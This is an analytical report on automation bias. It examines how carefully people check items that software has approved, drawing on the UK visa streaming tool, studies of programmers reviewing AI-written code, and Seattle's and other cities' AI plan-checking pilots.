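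Checking drawings takes much more work than checking prescriptions. The students needed a median of under three minutes to enter three medicines, and checking one of them meant opening a single page. When the software gave no alert, they didn't open that page in five orders out of six. Reviewing a set of drawings takes hours, and confirming one pass mark may mean finding the same stair on the floor plan, a section and a detail sheet. If people skip a check that takes seconds, there is little reason to expect them to do one that takes ten minutes, unless the department has decided which passes are worth checking and allowed time for them.

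## British visa applications rated green

From 2015 the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green before an officer decided them. It gave officers a different daily target for each colour, and so determined how much time they had for applications the software had passed. These targets assumed that officers would check green applications less, whereas the pilots, students and radiologists in the earlier cases mostly checked less of their own accord.

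*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), by David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, described an early version of the tool. The tool asked yes/no questions about the applicant and drew on data about past abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. Green meant low risk, amber medium and red high. An officer then had to decide whether the applicant met the Immigration Rules, for instance by having enough money for the trip and intending to go home afterwards.

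A green rating is a weaker pass than a "compliant" mark on a stair, because the tool estimated risk from facts about the applicant and didn't read the bank statements that the officer was supposed to assess. A false pass here is a green rating for someone who didn't qualify for a visa.

### Six minutes for a green application

Managers in Croydon, in south London, expected a trained officer to decide 75 green, 35 amber or 25 red visit visa applications a day. The targets in Istanbul were 70, 35 and 30. Over a seven-and-a-half-hour day, Croydon's targets allow six minutes for a green application, 13 for an amber one and 18 for a red one.

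The time spent on an application depended on its rating, even when the rating was accidental. Staff in Croydon recalled that someone had temporarily deleted one of the tool's questions, so some applications that would normally have been green were rated amber. This created extra work because amber applications required more scrutiny.

Bolt thought it sensible to sort applications this way, given the volume. Croydon received 13,560 green visit applications in January and February 2017. One officer would need 181 working days to process them at 75 a day, and 542 at the red rate. Moray and Inagaki would presumably approve of using the time saved on riskier cases. Six minutes may also be enough for someone who has visited Britain several times and always left on time.

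Bolt's report documents the targets and complaints from Croydon staff that managers cared more about quantity than quality. Bolt described a risk that officers would miss something, which demanding targets might make worse, but the report doesn't establish that the targets made them miss anything.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

The Home Office also required managers to review some decisions, mainly those that departed from the norm, such as refusing a green application or approving a red one. The counts below follow from the percentages Bolt gives for Croydon's visit visas in those two months.

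| Rating | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,066 | 494 |
| Amber | 2,969 | 693 |
| Red | 3,120 | 3,301 |

Five managers had to review the 494 green refusals and 3,120 red approvals, more than 3,600 decisions in total. They were not required to check the 13,066 green approvals, which made up 55% of all the decisions.

Such an audit can't find the false passes that officers miss. If an officer notices that a green applicant doesn't qualify, the officer refuses the visa and a manager reviews the case. If the officer doesn't notice, the decision matches the rating and nobody reviews it. Managers could learn whether officers wrongly refused any of the 494, but not how many of the 13,066 they should have refused. Without that number, managers can't calculate a catch rate. A building department would have the same problem if its supervisors looked only at cases where a reviewer had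 overruled the software.

Managers could also check a random sample of decisions, but those in Croydon told inspectors that they had been too short of staff to check any. Old approvals would also have been hard to check, because guidance told officers not to keep copies of documents when they approved a green application, and to record their reasons in a note. In 13 of the Croydon notes that inspectors sampled, the reasons were standard text that included "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low." The inspectors found no record of meaningful consideration in these cases.

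It is documented that the audit left out green approvals. None of the inspections tested whether officers checked less carefully because they knew about this omission, so that explanation is an inference.

### What a low refusal rate can show

Officers in Croydon refused 3.64% of green visit applications, compared with 18.92% of amber and 51.41% of red ones. We would expect this pattern if officers were approving green applications with little scrutiny, but also if they were checking every one carefully and the tool was good at identifying low-risk applicants.

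Suppose all 494 green refusals were correct. If 550 of the green applicants didn't qualify, officers caught 90% of the false passes. If 1,500 didn't qualify, officers caught 33%. The refusal rate is 3.64% in both cases.

The German screening study had recall rates from radiologists who didn't see the software's "normal" tag for comparison. The Home Office had no comparable group of officers deciding green applications without seeing the rating, so its figures can't show whether the rating changed anyone's decision, or whether the tool and an officer together did better than an officer alone.

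The inspectors' own sample gives some reason to doubt that wrong approvals were common. They examined 153 approvals and 157 refusals before going to the two offices, and disputed three of the approvals and 11 of the refusals. This evidence is weak because the results aren't broken down by colour, and because in 35 of the 160 visit cases too few documents remained for the inspectors to confirm that the decision was reasonable.

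Staff told inspectors that the rating was only a guide, but when inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to defend those decisions. This suggests that the rating carried some weight as evidence, at least after decisions had been made.

Officers felt able to overrule red ratings, since they approved almost half of the red visit applications. For settlement visas, which allow people to live in Britain, they approved a larger share of red applications (72%) than of amber ones (62.5%). But these figures are evidence only of how officers responded to warnings. An officer can be sceptical of red ratings and still rely on green ones, as Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies.

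### The Home Office's reply

Bolt warned of "confirmation bias", by which he meant an unconscious tendency to look for evidence that supports the rating and overlook evidence against it. When the rating comes from software, this is much the same as automation bias. He recommended that the Home Office change its reviews to account for this risk in green approvals.

The Home Office rejected the recommendation. It disagreed that the rating determined an officer's decision, because officers had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules. But a rating could bias officers without determining their decisions, by making them less likely to notice a problem, and a duty to assess every application doesn't show how carefully they do it.

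The reply did report one important change made after the inspection. Since April 2017, the required reviews had included a daily random check that would cover green approvals. Such a check can find false passes that officers have missed, so in principle it closed the gap that Bolt had identified, although the Home Office denied that the gap existed.

In December 2017, responding to a *Guardian* story, the Home Office (2017) said there was no evidence that its operational standards affected the quality of decisions. But until April that year, its required reviews had left out approvals of green-rated applications, so they would have missed much of any such evidence.

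After a second inspection in 2018 and 2019, Bolt was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically (*An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, 2020). He was less sure that they assessed every green one on its merits, given the daily targets, the limited capacity for reviews and Croydon's approval rate, which officials put at 99.5% for African visitors. Some decision makers complained of over-reliance on the tool, and a shortage of managers had led them to authorise some "light touch" reviews.

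Bolt therefore recommended a review system covering all three colours. The Home Office (2020) accepted the recommendation, but in its published response it explained how the tool worked and did not describe such a system.

### Extra work for an officer who disagrees

By the second inspection, an officer who wanted to refuse a green application generally needed a manager's approval, unless further checks had been made or something adverse had been found. According to the guidance, "Green cases should normally fall to be issued". Elsewhere, the Home Office's guidance warned against setting an expected approval rate for each colour, because this might lead to unconscious bias.

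Refusing a green application took more work in other ways too. The officer had to write a refusal notice and keep copies of the relevant documents, while an approval needed only a short note. In Croydon, officers did their own photocopying, and managers said the daily targets made no allowance for it. At all four offices inspectors visited for the second report, staff also felt that managers were reluctant to let them postpone a decision while they made further checks.

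All of this is documented, but its effect on decisions is not. The effect may have been modest, since Croydon's officers approved more than 3,000 red applications in two months even though those decisions also needed a manager's approval. However, a red rating already gives an officer a reason to examine an application closely, whereas with a green one the officer has to find a problem first and then do the extra work.

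A plan reviewer who overrules a pass mark will always have extra work, such as citing the code section. A department can at least avoid also requiring a supervisor's signature, or count the extra minutes towards the reviewer's target.

### From green to "non-complex"

The Home Office stopped using the streaming tool because of a different objection. In early 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, brought a legal challenge. They argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully by race and contained feedback loops that could lead to further discrimination, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023). The Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020 as part of its response. So few people were applying for visas during the pandemic that comparing decisions before and after the suspension would have shown little about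 the effect of the colours.

The replacement sorted applications as "complex" or "non-complex". At first, staff did this by hand using four criteria, including recent travel and whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of the applicant's income. In November 2021 the Home Office partly automated the process and named it the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). Non-complex applications go to junior officers, who approve them or pass them to the more senior officers who handle complex ones.

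Neal's inspectors found less sign of bias than Bolt had feared. In 81 of 100 randomly chosen applications, they were completely satisfied that the routing had not influenced the decision, though this doesn't mean that it had influenced the other 19. Officers deciding complex cases didn't appear to consider the routing. One manager said that under the old system, "red was refuse and green was issue", and that the routing now had less influence. Croydon's 2017 figures contradict the claim about red, since officers approved nearly half of the red visit applications, but are consistent with the claim about green.

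Disagreeing with the software could still take a lot of work. To move an application from non-complex to complex in Croydon, a member of the allocation team had to withdraw it from the junior officer, remove the junior officers one by one from a list of more than 100 names, and reassign it. In Liverpool, such applications waited until the next morning. Junior officers didn't have to do this work themselves, so it is unclear how much it discouraged them from passing cases up.

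### Scrutiny under CARS

The Home Office maintains that CARS doesn't make decisions. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) presents the findings of an inspection that Bolt led in 2025 after returning as chief inspector. Bolt agreed that CARS helps the department use its staff efficiently, but found that "the routing does affect the level of scrutiny an application receives". Between January 2024 and June 2025, CARS routed 21.2% of 4.2 million visit applications as complex, leaving more than 3.3 million as non-complex. Officers had to decide 35 to 80 non-complex applications a day, depending on the countries involved, or 22 to 35 complex ones. Junior officers received five days of training, and senior officers received 12.

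Some junior officers handling student visas felt that senior managers expected them to approve every non-complex application, though they identified some that needed a closer look and escalated them. Officers deciding work visas said pressure to meet targets meant they didn't always request checks or interviews when they should, and that an application held back for checks didn't count towards their daily total. The Home Office didn't use CARS for work visas, so their accounts are evidence about targets in general, not about the routing.

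The feedback loop that the campaigners described could also run in the other direction. One main source for CARS's risk profiles is past refusals for deception, such as submitting false documents. If officers look less closely at a group of applicants, they will presumably find fewer false documents, and the group will continue to look safe. This is an inference. The other main source, asylum claims by people who had received visas, should partly correct for the problem because it doesn't depend on what the officer noticed.

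Managers now review decisions that agree with the software. On one day a month, they check at least a quarter of the non-complex visit decisions an experienced officer makes that day, and at least half of the complex ones. This covers only a little over 1% of all non-complex decisions, but with millions of applications it could be enough to estimate how often officers wrongly approve them, if managers re-examine the evidence rather than just read the notes. The inspectors did not examine the scores from these reviews.

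They also learned of no attempt to find out whether the daily targets affected how many visitors overstayed. Overstays could reveal some of the mistakes after everyone has passed the case, as interval cancers do in breast screening. But the Home Office can't reliably tell who has left the country, and its visa staff don't routinely hear when enforcement officers serve a removal notice on someone whose visa they approved.

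## AI-written code that has passed its tests

The Home Office never learned how many of its green-rated applicants didn't qualify. Researchers who study programmers can avoid that problem by planting the faults themselves. Programmers also have long experience of reviewing code after an automated check. Someone who wants to change a shared program usually submits a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the change goes in. Automated tests often run first. Each test compares the code's output on a chosen input with the right answer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how many teams came to require passing tests before a person looked at the code, which left reviewers free to think about design.

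Reviewers wrote less once tests ran first. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) cites a finding that discussion fell considerably after projects adopted automated building and testing, while the number of changes made during review stayed about the same. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) reports a drop of about one comment per pull request across 685 projects. This may have been reasonable, with tests catching what reviewers used to point out, but neither finding includes the number of bugs that got through.

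People had written that code. Now an AI agent may write it, and the programmer has to judge code they did not write.

### Hidden defects in passing code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of supplied checks before they submitted it. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

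The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, wrong and failed the supplied checks in another, and wrong but passed them in the third (a false pass). In one false pass, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A member who had paid $50 and been fully refunded would still show a total of $50, and the checks didn't detect the error.

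Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. This rate isn't comparable to the catch rates from mammography or prescribing, because the experiment had no group that worked without the agent and none that read the same code without a passed check beside it. For the same reason, we can't tell from it how much the pass weakened anyone's scrutiny. Some defects were hard to see. Participants fixed the refund error 75% of the time, but only 8% fixed a timetable program that merged two classes when one began as the other ended. A programmer working alone might have missed that too, or made the same mistake.

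### Checks that could not find the fault

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants did at least one further check instead of simply accepting the pass. The counts below are based on the stages that Dissanayake and colleagues traced.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
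| Produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code, could miss the refund error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tried a test aimed at a particular requirement. One said they had run the test cases and the supplied checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Similarly, a plan reviewer does a general check by seeing that a stair looks ordinary in the stair detail, and a targeted check by measuring its steps against the permitted height.

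Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They then checked no more often, but more effectively. The share of hidden-defect tasks with a targeted check rose from 50% to 63%, and the share in which the participant recognised the defect through such a check rose from 31% to 54%. Only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant. Seeing the results may have taught people what to look for, but everyone saw them, so the improvement may instead have come from practice. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, which someone at work would be less likely to do.

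### Confidence, time and skill

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who fixed the defect were hardly more confident, so a supervisor would have learned very little by asking participants whether they were sure. Average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second.

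Reviewers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But they gave these ratings after the task, and someone who has just found a bug has good reason to feel thorough. The ratings also tracked changes within one person's work better than differences between people, so they would be a poor way to compare two reviewers.

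Tasks in which participants caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 when they missed it. The longer time includes repairing and retesting the code, which participants who missed the defect didn't have to do, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes of checking would have caught the other defects.

A second experiment avoids that problem because participants only had to give a verdict. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a program's result meets some condition. The programmers accepted 74% of the sound assertions but rejected only 49% of the faulty ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject a faulty assertion and 97 seconds to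 accept one. Finding a fault seems to take longer, but by much less than the first experiment suggests.

Kaufman and colleagues also found that putting a plain-English explanation beside the assertion didn't improve accuracy, and that explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people more confident than no explanation. A plan-checking tool that prints a short reason next to "compliant" could have the same effect.

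More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The result for skill is tentative, because participants rated their own skill and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy in their larger group.

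### After a visible failure

Under the attention account of complacency, people should check more carefully after noticing a failure. Dissanayake and colleagues could test this because one task in each round visibly failed its checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) when the defect was in the task right after the failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

If this is right, seeing the software fail helps only very briefly. A plan reviewer who catches the tool making an error on one stair might check the next one properly, find it sound and then go back to trusting the marks.

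The evidence is thin, however. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and different tasks fell in different positions, although the gap remained statistically significant after adjusting for each task's difficulty. The 9% is also suspiciously low. Participants who met the hidden defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure sharpens attention and the effect then wears off, people should return to about that level. Some of the drop below it is therefore probably due to chance, or to something particular to those six people. Across all the tasks, whether the hidden defect came before or after the visible failure made almost no difference.

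### Starting from an automated review

An AI can also write a review of the code, listing problems line by line, before a person starts reviewing it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the human review. Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, they included an unaided group. Twenty-nine developers produced 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. A third of the reviews started from nothing, a third from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and a third from a review that was presented as automated but that the researchers had written to include every planted problem.

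| | No automated review | ChatGPT's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT listed and mostly commented on the lines it pointed to. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were minor. They found no more of the planted problems, which two outside developers had rated as the most serious. Having to read each automated comment and check it against the code seems to have made the work longer, though not by a statistically significant amount.

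ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average. By the break-even rule, developers who would find 50% alone needed to catch about 14% of the problems ChatGPT missed. They caught roughly that share, so they found about as many problems with ChatGPT's reviews as they would have alone.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated review biased the developers, who barely looked for anything else. That may be true, but if ChatGPT found only problems that the developers would have found anyway, even a fully attentive developer would have ended up at 50%. The narrower spread of comments fits both explanations, because everyone reviewing a given program received the same automated review and kept most of it, so their comments were bound to fall on the same lines. With 24 reviews in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate gain or loss.

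GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current AI reviewer would presumably list more than 42% of the problems. The reviews that began with a complete list suggest that the results would be much better but reviewers would save no time. Those reviews can't show how well people check after using a very good tool, because a complete list leaves no problems for them to find.

### Newer evidence from 2026

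Recent experiments have mostly tested the effect of telling people that an AI wrote the code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a suggested change. They accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex, but whether the label named an AI or a human as the source made no statistically supported difference. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners, who looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated and scanned it just as closely. It didn't measure how many faults they found. An "AI-generated" label is closer to a warning than to a pass, so neither study tests what happens after software has approved the code.

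In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cited the Tufano experiment as its controlled evidence on AI-written reviews, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) called for controlled studies of automation bias in people who review AI-written code. Evidence on how human review changes over months of real work comes only from records, not controlled experiments.

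Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and their comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they acknowledge that the agents may have improved, in which case reviewers had fewer problems to comment on and were right to approve more.

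*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers on 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. In Meyer's terms, this is low compliance with the AI, but developers may still rely on it by skipping the lines it didn't comment on.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers a task outside software that looks more like plan review. An AI checked court filings requirement by requirement, and the people it assisted caught most of its mistakes. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its incorrect advice.

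### What a pass covers

A software test and a building-code check each cover only what someone wrote into them. The gym program passed because none of the supplied tests exposed the missing refund. Plan checking has the same gap as prescribing alerts, and the tools cities have tried so far cover only a small part of the building code.

A rule can also have a gap. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a program that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. An AI wrote an assertion that tested the answer only when the program returned true, so the assertion passed if the program wrongly returned false. A plan-checking tool that measures steps only where it recognises a stair could likewise pass a drawing with a stair it failed to recognise.

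AI reviewers without fixed tests can examine more, but they depend on the information they are given. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small trials in which AI review caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how obscure the relevant rule was. In one case, all five runs raised a different concern and declared the faulty code correct. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers reported that AI feedback could be wrong because the AI lacked project knowledge that was never made explicit.

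Plan reviewers have an advantage over programmers because the building code is published. A department can go through it section by section and mark which requirements the tool tests, which a programmer can't do with requirements nobody has written down. But programmers usually write a test for one program, while a plan-checking rule runs on every set of drawings. A gap in the rule can let the same fault pass in building after building until someone finds the gap.

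## Seattle's trial of AI plan checking, and other cities' tools

In 2025, Seattle tested 67 plan-checking rules in the CivCheck software on real permit applications. CivCheck's makers have worked with 13 jurisdictions in North America. The city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, completed in 2026, shows how often the software passed a design feature that a plan reviewer rejected.

### Intake, parallel reviews and correction cycles

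An application in Seattle goes through two stages. At intake, staff check that it is complete, for instance that it includes a site plan and signed forms. In plan review, an average of six teams work in parallel, each checking the design against its own part of the codes. The zoning team checks whether the lot allows the design, including the building's height and the size of its front yard. The "ordinance/structural" team checks the building itself, including its stairs, smoke alarms and fire separation.

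Each team either approves the design or sends back a list of corrections. If there are corrections, the applicant revises the drawings and another cycle begins. Small residential projects typically need two or three cycles at intake and almost four in plan review, and each cycle takes about a month.

A review cycle lasts as long as its slowest team takes, so the applicant gains nothing if software saves the zoning team a week while the drainage team is still working. Applicants save the most time when they avoid a whole cycle, but the software has to find every fault that would have caused it.

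CivCheck first uses AI to read the plans and turn their contents into structured data, which for a stair would include the height of the steps. Fixed rules then compare the data with the code and return a pass or a fail. The rules always give the same answer for the same data, so a false pass means either the AI misread the drawing or the rule left something out.

Users can see the logic behind each result, which should make a misreading easy to catch, because the reviewer only has to compare the software's number with the drawing. But reviewers complained that the interface was clunky, opened irrelevant documents by default and took extra navigation, all of which make it more work to check a pass.

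### What 91.7% agreement leaves out

The main trial covered 57 applications already in plan review. They were for small homes such as townhouses and backyard cottages, which come under a simpler code than larger buildings. Reviewers did their normal zoning and ordinance/structural reviews, and then opened CivCheck to see its results. CivCheck produced 1,262 results, or about 22 per application rather than the full 67, presumably because many of the checks, such as those for garages and ramps, don't apply to every home.

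| Result | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| CivCheck and the reviewer agreed | 91.7% | 1,157 |
| CivCheck passed it, the reviewer required a correction | 6.4% | 81 |
| CivCheck failed it, the reviewer approved it | 1.9% | 24 |

The city published the percentages, and we calculated the numbers from them. The 81 in the second row are false passes, which Seattle calls false positives. They average 1.4 per application.

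The probability that a pass mark is wrong is the 81 false passes divided by all the passes, but the city didn't publish the number of passes, so nobody can calculate it. The city also didn't publish the total number of corrections the reviewers required, so we can't calculate the share of faults that the software found, which is the *t* in the break-even rule. The table below uses three invented totals, all of which fit the published percentages.

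| Corrections that reviewers required | Of these, flagged by CivCheck | Share of faults found (*t*) | Passes | Share of passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 19% | 1,219 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 119 | 60% | 1,119 | 7.2% |
| 400 | 319 | 80% | 919 | 8.8% |

The last column changes little and can't fall below about 6.5%, so if the reviewers were right, at least one pass in about 15 was wrong. In the German breast screening study, radiologists who didn't see the "normal" tag found cancer in about one in 4,300 of the examinations that the software rated normal. Faults in drawings are much more common than cancers, so the higher rate doesn't mean that CivCheck is badly made, but it does give a plan reviewer far more reason than a radiologist to check a pass. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, including 100 minutes of redrawing, it would be worth spending about five minutes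 on each pass.

The share of faults found varies much more. If a reviewer working alone would find 85% of faults, the break-even catch rate is 81% in the first row and 26% in the last. At 91.7% agreement, the software could therefore be nearly useless to a department or good enough to make up for a fairly careless second check.

The City of Seattle's shorter summary, *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, describes the completeness checks as 87% accurate and the design checks as 92% accurate. The 87% is the share of problems that CivCheck found, but the 92% is the share of all results on which it agreed with the reviewer, including passes for items that clearly had no problems. If the reviewers required 200 corrections, a program that passed everything would have agreed with them 84% of the time.

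It also matters which faults CivCheck passed. The city listed the checks that applications failed most often, but not the ones CivCheck got wrong. Smoke and carbon monoxide alarms topped the ordinance/structural list, each with a fault in 44% of the sampled applications. (The percentages imply a sample of only 18.) A department would want to know whether the 81 false passes were mostly missing alarms or mostly buildings that covered slightly too much of the lot.

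### Reviewers who left no comment

The City of Seattle also measured agreement by whether reviewers sent feedback, which they could do when they thought a result was wrong or unclear. They commented on 86 results and did not comment on 1,176 (93.1%), which the city took to imply agreement.

The city's own figures show that reviewers sometimes disagreed with CivCheck without commenting. Their final decisions differed from CivCheck's on about 105 results, so even if all 86 comments were about those, they left no comment on at least 19. The 91.7% is therefore the better figure, because it is based on what reviewers decided, not on whether they commented.

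Reviewers miss faults too, though, and a fault that both the reviewer and CivCheck missed counts as agreement. Some of the 24 items that only CivCheck failed may have been real faults that the reviewer missed.

The report doesn't make clear whether the "final decisions" came from the normal review or from the buttons that reviewers clicked in CivCheck after seeing its result. If they came from the buttons, reviewers who saw a pass might have dropped corrections they had meant to require, in which case the true number of false passes would be higher than 81.

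CivCheck's staff also adjusted the checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations, and the results improved, so the latest version may be better than the average suggests. But some of the improvement may come from fitting the checks to particular applications and reviewers, and only a test on new applications could show how much.

### Problems outside the checks

The intake test shows the importance of coverage, the share of problems the software is set up to look for. CivCheck ran 34 completeness checks on 29 applications that staff had already screened. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending these applications back.

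| Reasons recorded by staff | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by CivCheck | 48 |
| Within its checks but not found | 7 |
| Outside its checks | 35 |
| Total | 90 |

CivCheck found 48 of the 55 problems it had checks for, or 87%, but only 53% of all 90 problems. It had no check for 35 of the 42 problems it missed, so better reading of the documents could have caught at most seven more.

CivCheck also flagged four land surveys as missing when staff had waived them. In one case, the site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. A rule could include this exception, but someone would have to think of it first.

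The time savings also depend on how many of the intake checks CivCheck can do. The city estimates that the 34 checks would have shortened the median intake from 54.5 days to 29, assuming that applicants fixed everything CivCheck found. It estimates that the median would fall to eight days if CivCheck could do every intake check. The city's main result, a 46-day reduction, comes from this second scenario, which nobody has tested.

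There is no comparable count for plan review. The city compared results only on the 67 checks and didn't publish how many other corrections reviewers required on the 57 applications, so nobody knows the value of *t* for a whole set of drawings. The city's codes contain thousands of requirements, but the 67 checks include many of those that applicants most often fail, so coverage isn't necessarily tiny.

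Low coverage doesn't harm the second check as long as reviewers know exactly what the tool covers. Reviewers who know that CivCheck has no check for roof ventilation will check the ventilation themselves. But reviewers who see 22 passes and no fails may assume the whole set of drawings is good and check the rest less carefully.

### A trial in which the reviewer went first

In Seattle's trial, reviewers finished their normal review before they opened CivCheck, so the items it marked compliant couldn't influence what they looked for. This made the trial a fair test of the software, because the city could compare two largely separate assessments.

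For the same reason, the trial can't show what happens to human scrutiny when the software checks first. Nobody checked a stair that already had a pass mark, so we don't know how many of the 81 false passes reviewers would have caught if they had seen the marks before starting. They would have caught about 32 at the rate of the Nottingham mammogram readers, who found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed. They would have caught 62 at the rate of the pharmacists with the simple display, and there is no good reason to prefer either figure.

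No published experiment appears to have measured how carefully plan reviewers check something that software has already passed. When Seattle staff discussed checklists in a focus group, though, they raised the risks of "reviewers focusing only on listed items" and of applicants treating the list as a substitute for the code. Their solution was to present checklists as a test of completeness and leave applicants responsible for meeting the whole code.

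One reviewer described the opposite effect, saying that CivCheck helped them find common minor corrections quickly and left more time for complicated code issues. Both effects could occur in the same office, or even in the same reviewer, who might check the structure more carefully but the stairs less so.

### Why Seattle chose completeness first

The city recommended a larger pilot in which applicants could choose to run their documents through such a tool before submitting them. The tool would check only for completeness, and every application would then go through the normal process.

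The reasons were mainly practical. Completeness checks have fewer and simpler requirements, so the software can cover more of them and is more likely to eliminate a whole cycle. Design checks would also need "careful expectation-setting", because an applicant might take a pass to mean that the design meets the code.

The recommendation limits the harm automation bias could do, though that wasn't among the city's main reasons for it. If software wrongly reports that an application includes a soil report, someone will probably notice when they need to read the report, but a builder may build a stair that the software wrongly marked as compliant.

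### Who receives the result

Other cities have already gone further. *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, an article by Sequeira, lists Baltimore, Denver and Los Angeles among those that have recently introduced such tools, and describes new federal money for automated permitting. Nearly all the official descriptions of these tools include a promise that people will make the final decision. The tools differ in who runs them and what the plan reviewer sees.

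According to the City of Austin's *Residential Plan Review Pre-Check Tool*, applicants can choose to upload plans for one to three new homes to software by Archistar, an Australian company, and receive a report by email. The software applies fixed rules and checks only zoning, so it does not check stairs or smoke alarms. City staff make the final decision in the official review.

Honolulu has required CivCheck for most residential projects since 1 September 2026. According to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*, plans that get through CivCheck carry its watermark and an identification number when they reach the city. Reviewers may also see output from a version for city staff. In *How tech sped up Honolulu’s housing permits*, CivCheck's chief executive, Dheekshita Kumar, says this version lists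 the relevant regulations, highlights key information and suggests whether the plans comply.

Los Angeles uses Archistar's software to check plans for rebuilding homes destroyed in the fires of January 2025. Applicants in both the city and the county submit the software's report with their permit application, and in the county a planner receives it, according to LA County's slides *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026). The slides list items the software can check, such as smoke alarms and stairways, and items it can't, such as structural plans, energy documents, plumbing and wiring.

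In Los Angeles, someone else may check the software's work before the planner does. Gordon (2025), writing for Archistar, reports that the company's local team reviews every plan. This should remove some false passes, but it may also encourage social loafing, because the planner comes after both the software and the company's staff.

Surrey, in British Columbia, has the most limited arrangement. Home designers use Archistar's software to look for zoning problems before they apply. In *City to expedite permitting through automated compliance tool ‘eCheck’*, the City of Surrey promises that the software will not remove the plan checker's role, but expects it to reduce the effort of checking plans.

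In Kingston, Ontario, city staff run Archistar's software themselves. City of Kingston's *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes* gives the start date as 31 August 2026. Applicants submit as before, and staff use the software for a first check of zoning, building code and completeness, then review every application. This is the closest of the five to the experiments in earlier sections, because the same office does both checks.

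| City | Who runs the software | What it checks | Who receives the result | Human review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Applicant, by choice | Zoning | Applicant | Official review by staff |
| Honolulu | Applicant, required | Completeness, zoning, building code | Applicant; staff receive watermarked plans | Official review by staff |
| Los Angeles | Applicant | Zoning, parts of the building code | Applicant and staff | Review by staff |
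| Surrey | Designer | Zoning | Designer | Plan checker keeps their role |
| Kingston | City staff | Completeness, zoning, building code | Staff, then applicant | Staff review every application |

The last column shows only whether a review happens. None of these cities has published information on how thorough its reviews are, or on whether reviewers check the items the software has passed as closely as the rest.

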